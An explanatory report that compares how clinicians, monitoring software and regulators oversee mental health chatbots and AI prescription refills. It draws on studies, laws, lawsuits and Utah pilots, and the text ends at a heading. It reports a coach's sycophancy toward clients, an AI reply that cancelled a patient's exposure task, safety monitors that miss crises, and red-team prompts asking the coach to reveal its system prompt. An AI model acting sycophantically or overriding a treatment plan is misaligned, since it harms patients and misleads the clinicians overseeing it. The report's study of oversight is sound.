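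No stops in 100 chats is reassuring, but it is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100. After the first 50 chats, the team also replaced the underlying model with a faster one because replies were taking too long. They expected little loss of quality, but each version was used in only about 50 chats, and no stops in 50 is consistent with a rate of nearly 6 in 100. Brodeur and colleagues add that patients may have behaved differently because they knew a physician was watching.

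| | Therabot | Mo | AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Therapy | Medical advice | Taking a history before an appointment |
| Reader | Research staff | GP on the chat service | Supervising physician |
| Time of reading | Probably after sending | Within 15 minutes of sending | Live |
| What the reader could do | Contact the patient, correct a reply | Hide a message, stop the chatbot, take over | Stop the chat, correct errors afterwards |
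| What readers did | 15 safety interventions, 13 corrections | 3 messages hidden out of 1,265 | No stops and 3 remarks in 100 chats |
| Patients seeking mental health care | Included | Passed to a human when there were signs of distress | Excluded |

The last row shows why a therapy service can learn only a limited amount from Mo and AMIE. Google's team excluded mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for psychiatric concerns in earlier simulations. One patient with such a concern still started a chat, because the medical record listed a different complaint from the one the patient wanted to discuss. The physicians who supervised AMIE also mentioned a hypothetical risk that it would over-validate health anxiety, a fault very similar to the one in the bus conversation.

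These studies show that a team can read every conversation for a few weeks or months. None of them had a comparison group whose chatbot conversations went unread, so they don't show how much harm the reading prevented.

### Reading a reply and being there when it arrives

Having a clinician review every message protects patients to very different degrees, depending on when the review happens. A clinician who must approve each reply before it is sent can stop a bad one from reaching the patient, but this delays every reply. A clinician who watches live sees a bad reply at the same time as the patient and can step in within seconds. A clinician who reads the log the next day can only try to repair any harm the reply has done.

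Mo's 15-minute rule falls between watching live and reading the next day. Mo typically answered in 0.2 minutes and patients in 1.1, so they could exchange messages about eleven times before the first review was due. Mo sent only about four messages per conversation, so many patients could have finished the chat, and perhaps acted on the advice, before that deadline. GPs may often have reviewed messages sooner than the rule required, but Lizée and colleagues do not report how long the reviews took. The GP's closing message to the patient was probably a more dependable safeguard than the 15-minute rule.

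How quickly someone must read a conversation depends on the kind of harm. A patient who describes a plan to kill herself needs a person to step in within minutes. The patient in the bus conversation needed someone to step in before she left for work. The clinical director who opened the log on Wednesday morning was too late for that journey, but the therapist could still have set the task again for Thursday. For slow harm like this, it may help more if someone who knows the treatment plan reads the log the next day than if a stranger glances at it sooner.

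### State laws that require a clinician

Several American states have written parts of this view into law, and National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* compares those laws. Maine and Illinois (in a 2025 law) require a qualified professional to provide psychotherapy. Having a clinician read a chatbot's logs afterwards would probably not meet that requirement, because the chatbot would still have delivered the therapy.

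Colorado's HB 26-1195, in force since August 2026, bars companies from presenting AI as a therapist but still lets them offer a mental health chatbot. From January 2027, a separate Colorado law will stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy.

Colorado and Maine have similar rules for clinicians who use AI in their own work. The software may not make independent clinical decisions, but it may produce therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans if the clinician reviews and approves them. Illinois has much the same rule, and also forbids therapists to use AI to "detect emotions or mental states", even if they review the result. That could restrict how a clinic supervises a chatbot, because a safety model that rates patients' messages for suicidal intent comes close to detecting a mental state.

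Other states have taken different approaches. Nevada bans AI mental health chatbots and generally limits therapists to using AI for administrative tasks, while Utah expressly allows these chatbots if they disclose that they are AI.

Review and approval works well for a treatment plan, because the plan can wait until a clinician has read it. A chat consists of hundreds of small replies, and it's unclear which of them amount to clinical decisions. When the software told the patient that the bus would still be there next week, it changed her treatment just as an edit to the plan would have. A clinician could have approved every formal document in the case without seeing that reply.

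### The argument over California's SB 903

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from San Diego, wrote SB 903. His office describes AI as a tool for licensed professionals that "cannot be the professional itself". The bill that reached the governor would have limited AI in psychotherapy to administrative and supplementary support, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). A licensed professional would have had to review and approve any therapeutic decision, diagnosis, treatment plan, detection of emotion or triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and of what kind) that came from AI. Software could have held therapeutic conversations with patients only if the FDA had cleared it for that use, and companies could not have marketed chatbot conversations as therapy.

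The supporters wanted to protect patients and, by Padilla's own account, to keep professionals from being displaced. The Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some limits* (2026) quotes Le Ondra Clark Harvey, head of the California Behavioral Health Association. She told lawmakers that chatbots can give inaccurate information or mishandle a crisis, and that the difference between a clinician and an automated response "can be life altering".

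The opponents mostly objected to the restrictions inside clinics. Robert Boykin of TechNet, which represents technology companies, told the newspaper that every county in California was short of behavioural health workers and that the bill "puts a clinician bottleneck in front of the intake and screening tools". The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association jointly argued that existing licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy by AI, so the bill would add little except limits on useful screening and scheduling tools. The medical association opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, although the psychologists' and therapists' associations sponsored it.

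Amendments meant to make the bill less strict seem to have left it open to this criticism. The June version banned AI from detecting emotions or assessing how urgently someone needed care. In July, the Assembly committee's amendments allowed such uses with a licensed professional's review and approval. The new wording was more permissive, but a clinic screening hundreds of people a week would have needed a clinician to sign off each result.

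Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. National Law Review quotes his objection that it would limit clinicians' use of tools, including by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". Holland & Knight add that he thought its definitions were broad enough to harm legitimate tools not intended to replace psychotherapy. He invited a narrower version. His reasons concern routine screening and do not settle whether a clinician should read what a chatbot says to a patient in therapy.

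On the same day he signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs care, and will bar them from letting AI independently perform work that legally requires a licence. He also vetoed AB 2575, which would have stopped companies that build or deploy clinical AI from arguing that they were not responsible for harm because a clinician had failed to override the software. Without that bill, a supplier may still make this argument against a clinician who was asked to read every log, citing the record that she opened a conversation and missed the bad reply.

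Padilla has said that he will reintroduce SB 903. He cannot do so before the next legislative session opens on 7 December 2026.

### What it would cost in clinicians' time

Therabot's figures allow a rough estimate. Its users averaged 6.18 hours of use, which a summary by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health gives as a total for four weeks. But the summary also mentions a user who was active on 60 days, so the average may cover a longer period. The table below therefore shows estimates for both four and eight weeks.

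Suppose a clinician has 40 patients who all use the software as much as Therabot's users did. Watching every chat live, as the physicians in Boston did, would take her as many hours as the patients spent chatting. Reading the logs afterwards is quicker. If each of a patient's 260 messages gets one reply, messages and replies average 40 words, and she reads 200 words a minute, one patient's log would take about an hour and three quarters.

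| Clinician's hours per week for 40 patients | If the use was spread over four weeks | If it was spread over eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Watching every chat live | 62 | 31 |
| Reading every log afterwards | 17 | 9 |

She could see all 40 patients herself for an hour each week in 40 hours. On the four-week figures, watching the software treat them would take longer. Reading the conversations afterwards would be faster, but it would still take two days of her week, not counting the time she needs to write notes, check treatment plans and make phone calls. A rule like Mo's would also require someone to be on duty whenever patients can write. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least four and a half full-time clinicians, though each could watch several chats at once. Alan limited Mo's hours to between 9 am and 11 pm.

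Even clinicians who have agreed to read the conversations do not always manage to. In the Boston study, treating clinicians received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they reported they had not had a chance to look at either. This was partly because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to email the documents.

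Supporters can reply that how much work this takes each clinician depends on who does the reading. At five minutes each, the 350,000 conversations from Grow Therapy's coach would take about 29,000 hours, or some 17 years of one clinician's working time, which would be hard for a central team to manage. But about 12,500 of the company's providers have a client who uses the coach, and if they had shared the conversations equally, each would have had 28 to read, or a little over two hours' work. They would also be the best readers, since they know the treatment plans. However, each provider would see only a few patients' logs, so all of them could miss a change that made the software slightly worse for everybody.

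A blunter reply is that a service which can't afford to read its chatbot's conversations should offer the chatbot to fewer people. That is reasonable for a clinic whose patients could otherwise see a therapist. It is much harder to defend where the alternative is a waiting list, and TechNet's argument about shortages is strongest there. Lizée and colleagues leave the software's effect on physicians' workload to future research, so the Mo study doesn't settle whether supervised software saves any time.

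All these estimates assume that a clinician who reads a bad reply will recognise it, but one who is tired or trusts the software too much may not.

### Who may read what a patient wrote

Patients may object to a clinician reading every conversation because they tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else.

In the United States, the law on who may read a log depends first on who runs the software. The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to most health providers, to insurers, and to contractors who handle records for them. Broadly, it lets a clinic's staff use patients' records for treatment and quality review without asking permission each time. For quality review, they should see no more than the job requires, so a clinic that wanted a second team to read every word would need a good reason. HIPAA gives special protection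 to psychotherapy notes, which a therapist writes and keeps apart from the main record. A stored chat that several staff use would probably not qualify.

HIPAA may not cover an app that a company sells directly to the public. California will close part of that gap in January 2027, when AB 1979 starts treating businesses that offer health care chatbots to consumers as health providers under the state's medical confidentiality law (Sheppard, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*, 2026). The change applies only for the purposes of that law, so it does not make the companies licensed clinics or require them to employ someone to read conversations.

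A patient who agrees to one use of a chat, such as a clinician reading it, has not necessarily agreed to others, such as a supplier's engineers studying it later. On a dedicated screen, Mo's users consented to automated processing of their health data by a language model, then chose between starting with Mo and waiting for a physician. In Boston, patients signed a research consent form and a HIPAA authorisation, and knew that a physician would be watching. The hospital removed names and other identifying details from the transcripts before Google received them.

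Under SB 903, a patient would have had to agree by a clear and specific act before AI recorded or transcribed her therapy session. Accepting general terms of use would not have counted. She could have withdrawn her consent later, and refusing would not have affected her right to care. A clinic could apply the same standard to human readers by telling patients who reads the logs, how soon and for what purpose. But a clinic that insists on reading every conversation can't let a patient refuse the reader and still use the chatbot, so it would have to offer her another form of care.

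People may say less when they know that a clinician will read the conversation. Jacobson's impression was that people felt comfortable with Therabot partly because a bot would not judge them, and a human reader might. If patients hold back suicidal thoughts for this reason, the log will make them look safer than they are. It would also be worse evidence about the software, since it would not show how the software handles the subjects that patients avoided.

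The three studies offer only hints. Therabot's users disclosed suicidal thoughts while staff were reading everything, and several told the bot they loved it. In Boston, fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, but the study had no unwatched group, so we can't tell whether the physician on the call made them more or less wary. Mo's users trusted the information they received about as much as patients who spoke only to physicians did. Lizée and colleagues think the GP's closing message helped maintain that trust, which suggests that a visible human can sometimes reassure people. But those patients had asked medical questions, and the service had already handed anyone who showed signs of distress over to a human.

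Disclosure probably also depends on who reads the logs. Some patients may mind their own therapist reading them less than a stranger at the supplier, because they have already chosen to confide in the therapist. Others may prefer the stranger, especially if they want to complain about the therapist or admit that they skipped the homework. A direct test would randomly assign patients to be told either that their therapist reads the logs or that software screens the logs and staff read only what it flags, then compare what the two groups disclose. Both statements would have to be true, so the clinic would need to run both kinds of oversight at once.

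## The view that software should read everything and clinicians a sample

At Grow Therapy, software scores every conversation that clients have with the coach, and clinicians read some of them. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, most of whose authors work for the company, gives two reasons for this arrangement. The coach held 352,649 conversations in about ten months, or roughly 1,160 a day, which is more than a central team could read. Reading them all might also make patients less safe, because people are poor at watching for rare errors and may well start to skim after hundreds of harmless conversations, and errors get rarer as the software improves.

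Grow Therapy therefore tries to direct its clinicians to the conversations most likely to contain a problem. It doesn't publish what share they read. If they read 2 per cent, at five minutes each, the work would take about 590 hours over the ten months, or some 14 hours a week, compared with 29,000 hours for reading everything. But most conversations would then have no human reader at the company, so the plan works only if the software picks out the ones that contain problems.

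### Limits and tests before release

Grow Therapy describes its safeguards as three layers, and the first is a set of limits and tests. In the system prompt, the company instructs the coach to help clients reflect and practise skills between appointments. The coach must not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide a client through traumatic memories or handle a crisis. In those cases it should refer clients to their provider or to crisis services.

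Clear limits make logs easier to check, because any reader can tell that a reply recommending a drug breaks the rules. The reply about the bus is harder to classify because it changed the treatment plan without mentioning it.

Before a new version of the prompt goes live, one language model plays a client over several turns while another answers as the coach. In one scenario, the client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that she is taking more of her prescribed medicine than she should. In others, someone claiming to be a developer asks to see the system prompt, or a client with a mild worry tests whether the coach overreacts. A separate language model then scores the conversations using a rubric written by clinicians. It scores them on 20 dimensions, according to Smalley's *Building coach*, an article on the company's engineering blog. Staff compare samples of these scores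 with human ratings. Therapists also tried the coach before launch, and an outside security firm attacks it.

Clinicians can test a new prompt in "shadow mode", on live messages but without affecting what clients see. A version that passes then goes to some clients while others keep the old one, so a bad update would not reach everyone at first. The company compares the two versions on quality, safety and measures such as changes in clients' mood.

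A switch of models could bypass these stages. If the main model's supplier has an outage, Grow Therapy's staff can change a setting to move the coach to another supplier's model. Smalley points out that this keeps the service running, but some clients might then talk to a different model for an evening, and a reviewer would know only if the log stored the model version for each message.

### A second model checks each message

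In the second layer, two language models read each message from the client at the same time. One writes the coach's reply, and the other looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency. If it finds none, the client receives the reply.

When the concern is moderate, the coach checks on the client's safety and offers resources. It might ask a client who describes conflict at home whether she feels safe there. Only a serious concern triggers the pause and the alert to the therapist, and the client then sees crisis resources such as the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

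Smalley explains that the company would rather occasionally frustrate a client with a needless interruption than miss a crisis. She reports that the system correctly identifies 99 per cent of potential safety concerns, but she does not give the number of cases or explain who decided which were real. A model can reach a high detection rate by flagging very freely, so the figure means little without the number of false alarms.

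Nobody watches the chats live. Grow Therapy's *Coach*, a help page for therapists, says that the alert appears in the therapist's dashboard. Smalley adds that the company's clinicians, as well as the therapist, can restore access if they find that it was a false alarm.

The patient can turn on a private mode during a conversation, and her therapist then sees only the messages that the system flags as a potential safety concern. This may help patients who would otherwise hold back, but it makes the therapist depend on the software's judgement. If the patient had written about the bus in private mode, her therapist would probably never have seen the exchange, because nothing either side wrote suggests danger. Only the company's quality staff might have come across it.

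Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub* states that the company deletes coach chats 60 days after a client's care ends. This is good for privacy, but anyone comparing this autumn's replies with last autumn's would have only the conversations of clients who had stayed in care, and clients who left may have had worse conversations.

### Which conversations clinicians read

The third layer looks for problems across the whole service. The automated evaluator scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Smalley says it scores each reply as the coach writes it and updates the total as the chat goes on. It also searches for safety concerns that the second layer missed and sends any it finds to the clinical team.

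Licensed psychologists and clinical social workers then read a selection:

- Safety events come first. The reviewers can check whether a pause was necessary.
- They read low-scoring conversations more often than the rest, since these are the likeliest to be poor.
- They also read more of the unusually long conversations. Smalley's totals of 600,000 messages and 100,000 conversations imply an average of about six messages, so a long chat is an exception, and models are more likely to lose their usual character in long, emotional ones.
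- They read a random sample of the conversations that nothing flagged. This is the best protection against an evaluator that has the wrong idea of a good reply. A service that dropped the random sample to save time would mostly find errors that its software already knew how to recognise.

The order of reading depends on how the evaluator combines its scores. The company's paper includes an invented conversation in which a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder. The coach takes the client's side, calls the relationship unhealthy and suggests keeping away from the friend. The evaluator rates the conversation "Unacceptable" for sycophancy, effectiveness and keeping to the coach's role, but "Good" for empathy and "Acceptable" for overall quality. If the reading list followed the overall rating, a conversation like this one could be far down the list. The paper does not explain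 which score sets the order.

Grow Therapy also does not explain how much its clinicians read. *Responsible AI in mental health*, its white paper by Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, describes reviews of "a portion of all interactions". The company's resource hub mentions "routine reviews", while on its help page the company tells therapists that a small team may read messages "on rare occasions". All three could describe the same practice, but a clinical director could not tell from them whether clinicians read one conversation in ten or one in ten thousand. The white paper advises mental health professionals to ask any supplier how often people review conversations, how they choose them and what happens when they find a problem. It answers the last two questions for the coach, but not the first.

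### Two faults that the reviewers found

Reviewers noticed that the safety system was sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they didn't need. A panic attack can bring a racing heart, breathlessness and a fear of dying, so a model that looks for emergencies might mistake it for one. The mistake could harm the client, because seeing a crisis number on the screen may confirm her belief that she is in danger, which CBT for panic tries to correct.

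The reviewers concluded that the safety thresholds were too sensitive to these expressions of distress. Staff recalibrated the thresholds, and a later evaluation found that the system interrupted needlessly less often and still detected genuine concerns as well as before. The company gives no figures for either result.

This fault was probably one of the easier ones to find, because every needless pause counts as a safety event and goes to the front of the reading list. A crisis that the safety model misses raises no alert, so it is found only if the evaluator's separate search or the random sample picks it up, or if the therapist hears about it. Reviewers will therefore tend to see more false alarms than missed crises. If they keep adjusting thresholds in response, the system could become less sensitive over time, even though each change has a reasonable explanation. The check on genuine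 concerns is meant to prevent this, so its figures would be worth publishing.

The other fault was sycophancy. When clients described conflicts with other people, the coach reinforced their account instead of helping them consider their own part in the conflict. One such reply looks like sympathy. Reviewers recognised the fault from a pattern across conversations, which a therapist with two or three clients using the coach would have struggled to see.

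The team traced the pattern to the memory window. Over many turns, the coach had accumulated the client's view of the dispute and increasingly copied her emotional stance. Staff gave the model less of the earlier conversation, and a later evaluation found that its sycophancy score had measurably improved.

This is the best evidence for the company's approach, since people noticed a subtle problem, found a cause and had it fixed. The re-check is less convincing because the improved score may have come from the automated evaluator, which may have missed the pattern before clinicians pointed it out. A stronger test would have been to give clinicians conversations from before and after the change without telling them which were which.

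Shortening the coach's memory makes it less likely to absorb a client's grievances, but it may also make the coach forget something important that she wrote earlier. OpenAI, by contrast, has added notes to ChatGPT that carry safety concerns from one conversation to the next. Grow Therapy could combine the two approaches by giving the coach a short memory and the safety model a long one. Its paper does not mention whether the change affected both models.

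### What the fourfold difference means

The main figure in the company's favour is that clinicians judged a conversation to be lower quality about four times as often when the evaluator had flagged it as such than when it had not. This shows that the evaluator's scores are better than chance, but not how many poor conversations the system catches.

The same ratio could describe very different services. If 4 per cent of flagged conversations and 1 per cent of the others are poor, a clinician reviews 96 of every 100 flagged conversations needlessly. If the rates are 80 and 20 per cent, one in five unflagged conversations is poor.

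The share of poor conversations that carry a flag depends on how many conversations the evaluator flags. Let f be the flagged share of all conversations and r the rate of poor ones among the unflagged. The flagged ones are then poor at a rate of 4r, and

share of poor conversations flagged = 4rf / (4rf + r(1 − f)) = 4f / (1 + 3f)

The rate r cancels out, so the result is the same for a good service and a bad one.

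| Share of all conversations flagged | Share of poor conversations that carry a flag |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |

The company would have to flag a fifth of its conversations to include even half of the poor ones. That would have been about 70,000 conversations in ten months, probably more than its clinicians could read. The extra reading of safety events and long chats would find some of the rest. The paper's claim that the flags capture "a substantial proportion of quality concerns" needs a number, but it reports neither the share of conversations flagged nor the rate of poor ones among flagged or unflagged conversations.

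The paper also omits the number of conversations that clinicians reviewed, so readers can't tell how precise the ratio is. If the reviewers saw the evaluator's score before giving their own, they may have been inclined to agree with it, which would inflate the ratio. Disagreement among the reviewers would lower it, because random errors in judgement make two groups look more alike. The paper reports no measure of agreement between the reviewers, which is a serious omission because six trained raters of CBT sessions agreed only moderately with one another.

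The flags are also hard to interpret. When the evaluator had flagged a conversation, clinicians were less likely to consider it a problem if the safety system had also stepped in. The company says this is because the safety system had often already moved the client on to something more suitable. Another possibility is that the evaluator marked the conversation down because the client was in distress or the chat had broken off, even though the coach had done nothing wrong.

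The paper does not measure whether patients got better. The evaluator found that 61.9 per cent of conversations ended with a shift towards more positive or hopeful language, and that the client showed more motivation or readiness to act in 64.9 per cent. Ramotar and colleagues call these language patterns "early signals, not clinical proof". They may not even be a good signal, because sycophancy could raise the first figure. The patient who stayed off the bus thanked the software, and her messages would probably have counted as more positive at the end than at the start. A useful measure of benefit would be whether she took the bus the following week, or how her panic symptoms had changed after two months.

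The evidence also comes almost entirely from the company. Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow Therapy. A fourth, Ethan Goh of Stanford, advises the company and sits on its advisory panel, and the fifth is working with it on other research. They declare all of these ties except Goh's panel seat, which Grow Therapy lists in its white paper.

Grow Therapy has also announced a study led by Jonathan Chen at Stanford, in which psychiatrists will judge how leading AI models respond to mental health crises. The cases will come from coach conversations that the screening systems sent for human review. Researchers could learn a lot about the models from these cases, but they can't use them to count the crises that the screening missed.

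### When nobody acts on a flag

A flag protects a patient only if it leads to action. Grow Therapy's system pauses the coach automatically, even if nobody opens the alert, and leaves the patient with a helpline number. A person can then help her only if she calls or her therapist looks at the dashboard. The company's pages for therapists give no deadline for opening an alert and do not explain who covers for a therapist on holiday, so an alert late on a Friday could wait until Monday.

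The patient might also turn to a general chatbot that nobody supervises. The company acknowledges this but says clients generally see the advantage of a supervised tool. That may be less true of someone whose coach has just cut her off.

Other companies send their alerts to different people. Alan's chatbot, Mo, passed distressed users to a human and ran only when doctors were available. OpenAI notifies parents about safety concerns in their teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and has announced similar notifications to a named contact. A parent may respond faster than a therapist who is asleep, but is not trained to assess risk, and some teenagers' problems are with their families.

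The clearest allegation that a company left its own flags unused comes from the lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint*, by his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It allegedly gave 181 of them a confidence score above 50 per cent and 23 a score above 90 per cent. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, and that the company could flag messages for human review but chose not to use its powers to intervene in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

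OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company's court filing, ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context, but it does not address the number of flags. The case was still under way in August 2026, when CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* described the parents' campaign for new laws.

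Both sides' figures could be correct, because software can tell a user 100 times to seek help without anyone at the company learning that he is in danger.

If the complaint's figures are right, they also suggest that a clinic should track each patient's flags over time. His weekly flags allegedly rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025. A therapist might reasonably not telephone a patient over one message that scored 55 per cent, but a rise like that would justify a call. A chart of total flags for the whole service would hide such a rise among thousands of other patients. Checking only the latest message can also mislead, since the complaint alleges that the last image he uploaded, which showed preparations for suicide, scored 0 per cent for self-harm risk.

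Other lawsuits against OpenAI describe failures at different points. In one, reported by Hamit (2026) in *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*, a mother alleges that the company's systems never flagged her daughter's conversations for human review. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

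People did read the flagged conversations in the case of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's software flagged the alleged shooter's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and that the company closed it. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies that it made the decision this way. The alleged shooter opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the attack.

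Someone has to decide in advance who may act on a flag and how. Calling the police has drawbacks. In September 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). A therapy service knows who the patient is, so it can take the gentler step of having a clinician phone her.

The workload could be manageable. Suppose the coach's safety model paused one conversation in 50, or about 7,000 in ten months. If these alerts were shared equally among the 12,500 providers whose clients use the coach, each provider would receive one about every 18 months, too rarely to form a habit of checking. A central team would receive about 23 a day. At ten minutes each, they would take about four hours, so the company could probably afford a duty clinician to telephone any patient whose therapist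 has not opened an alert within an hour.

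## The view that review should shrink as the record grows

Under staged autonomy, clinicians review every conversation until the screening software reaches an agreement rate that the clinic set beforehand, and then they read only flagged conversations and samples. The agreement rate is the share of the software's decisions that a reviewing clinician would also have made. A clinic that keeps reading every conversation soon runs short of clinicians, while one that reads only flagged conversations and samples from the start has to trust the software before anyone knows what it misses.

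Staged autonomy has attractions besides saving time. Setting the threshold for reducing review in advance makes it harder for a clinic to stop reading logs merely because its reviewers are tired or its budget is tight. Reviewing every conversation for a period also shows how often unflagged conversations go wrong, a rate missing from Grow Therapy's paper.

Doctors earn independence in a similar way. One route to a physician's licence under the Utah Code requires 12 months of residency, further training, and an advance agreement to surrender the licence without formal proceedings. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, applies the idea to software, listing a state-monitored "digital residency" among the ways the state might one day license it.

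The comparison with a medical resident is imperfect. A supplier can replace an AI therapist's software overnight, whereas a resident who has learned to renew prescriptions safely is still the same doctor the next day. The resident has also passed examinations across all of medicine, so her supervisor can expect some sound judgement from her in cases unlike any he has watched. And research on therapist drift gives little reason to think that supervision can safely stop once a therapist has qualified.

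### Utah's agreement with Legion Health

The closest thing to a working example in mental health covers prescriptions, not therapy. The Utah Office of AI Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, and a profession's regulator can together waive a rule for one company for 12 months while the state monitors the results. Utah signed such an agreement with Legion Health, an online psychiatry clinic, in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

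Legion's software may renew a stable patient's existing medication, such as an antidepressant. It may not start a drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. The patient proves who she is, shows that she has a prescription and answers a few questions about how she is doing. The software must hand her over to a clinician if she asks, or if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or a pregnancy.

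A licensed physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the physician and the software must agree in more than 98 per cent of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone out, and the threshold is more than 99 per cent. Legion is therefore allowed at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second, though even agreement on all 250 would leave some doubt about the true rate. The stricter threshold in the second stage makes sense, because the patient may have taken the pills by the time a physician spots a wrong renewal. After these two stages, the reviewers read only a random sample each month.

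Legion must also tell the state every month how many renewals its software accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what complaints or harm followed. The state has promised not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company, but a patient who is harmed can still sue.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's public page on the pilot, *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, describes the stages but does not give an agreement rate or the stage Legion has reached.

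### The first results from Doctronic

Utah's earlier agreement, with the telehealth company Doctronic, has produced some figures. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs, from asthma inhalers to antidepressants, and the service launched in January 2026. The patient photographs her pill bottle or its label, and the software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and asks whether the drug still works. Finally, it recommends a renewal or refers the request to a physician.

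The stages resemble Legion's. An important difference is that the contract, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, names physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no figure for it. Nobody can therefore compare the first results with a target that Doctronic committed to in advance.

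TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports those results, which cover five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The software escalated the other 28 per cent, and physicians judged 69 per cent of those escalations appropriate. Multiplying these percentages gives the following figures.

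| Of every 100 requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 66 | 6 (wanted more information first) |
| Software escalated to a physician | 19 | 9 (thought it overly cautious) |

So physicians agreed with about 85 decisions in 100. The nine disagreements took up some of a physician's time and may have delayed a patient's medicine. The six are more serious, because in a later phase those prescriptions would have gone straight to the pharmacy, though this doesn't mean that six patients in 100 were in danger. The physician typically wanted something like a laboratory result before deciding. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, records no serious safety incidents. It lists the disagreements up to then as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk,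 based on ratings that Doctronic supplied using a published scale.

A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and usually thought the request unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. That figure is generous, because nobody seems to have sought a second opinion on the 91 per cent of cases in which the first physician agreed, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. Even 97 per cent would have fallen short of Legion's first threshold.

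The reviewers behind these results all worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered, so they could have missed a symptom it never asked about. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that the pharmacy database shows only what patients collected, while a full health record might show failing kidneys or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for anyone on an antidepressant. The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access to their records or offer a free video appointment, but let them decline both.

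In July, Doctronic's executives expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first phase after seven months. The rule for leaving that phase has become stricter. Under the original contract, physicians had to check renewals for the first 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medications must now reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and that the office must approve the move. If the groups match the nine or more classes in the contract's drug list, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list has advanced. A group could still pass mainly on its safest drug, because the list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a far riskier blood thinner.

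Doctronic's first term ends in October 2026, and Utah must decide whether to extend it. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that the experiment now also includes pilots by the companies Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems have signed on.

### An agreement rate for therapy

A renewal is a yes-or-no decision, so two people can easily tell whether they agree. An automated therapist sends hundreds of replies, and the clinic would have to decide what counts as a disagreement. That choice can change the result, as the trial of Alan's medical chatbot, Mo, shows. GPs rated 45 of its 1,265 messages poor and hid only three. If every poor rating counts as a disagreement, the agreement rate is 96.4 per cent and Mo would fail Legion's first test. If only the hidden messages count, the rate is 99.8 per cent and Mo would pass the second test.

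A bar of 98 per cent agreement may also be higher than two good clinicians could reach with each other. Even trained raters of CBT sessions agree only moderately, and some would no doubt disagree about whether the reply about the bus was kind or harmful. One answer is to require the software to agree with clinicians as often as clinicians agree with each other, which Doctronic already does, according to Utah's slides. But that rewards a clinic for having inconsistent reviewers, because the bar drops as they disagree more. It would be safer to set a strict limit on a few serious faults that reviewers can recognise reliably, such as a missed hint of suicide or a reply that cancels a task in the treatment plan, and a looser standard for general quality.

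### The licensing board's objections

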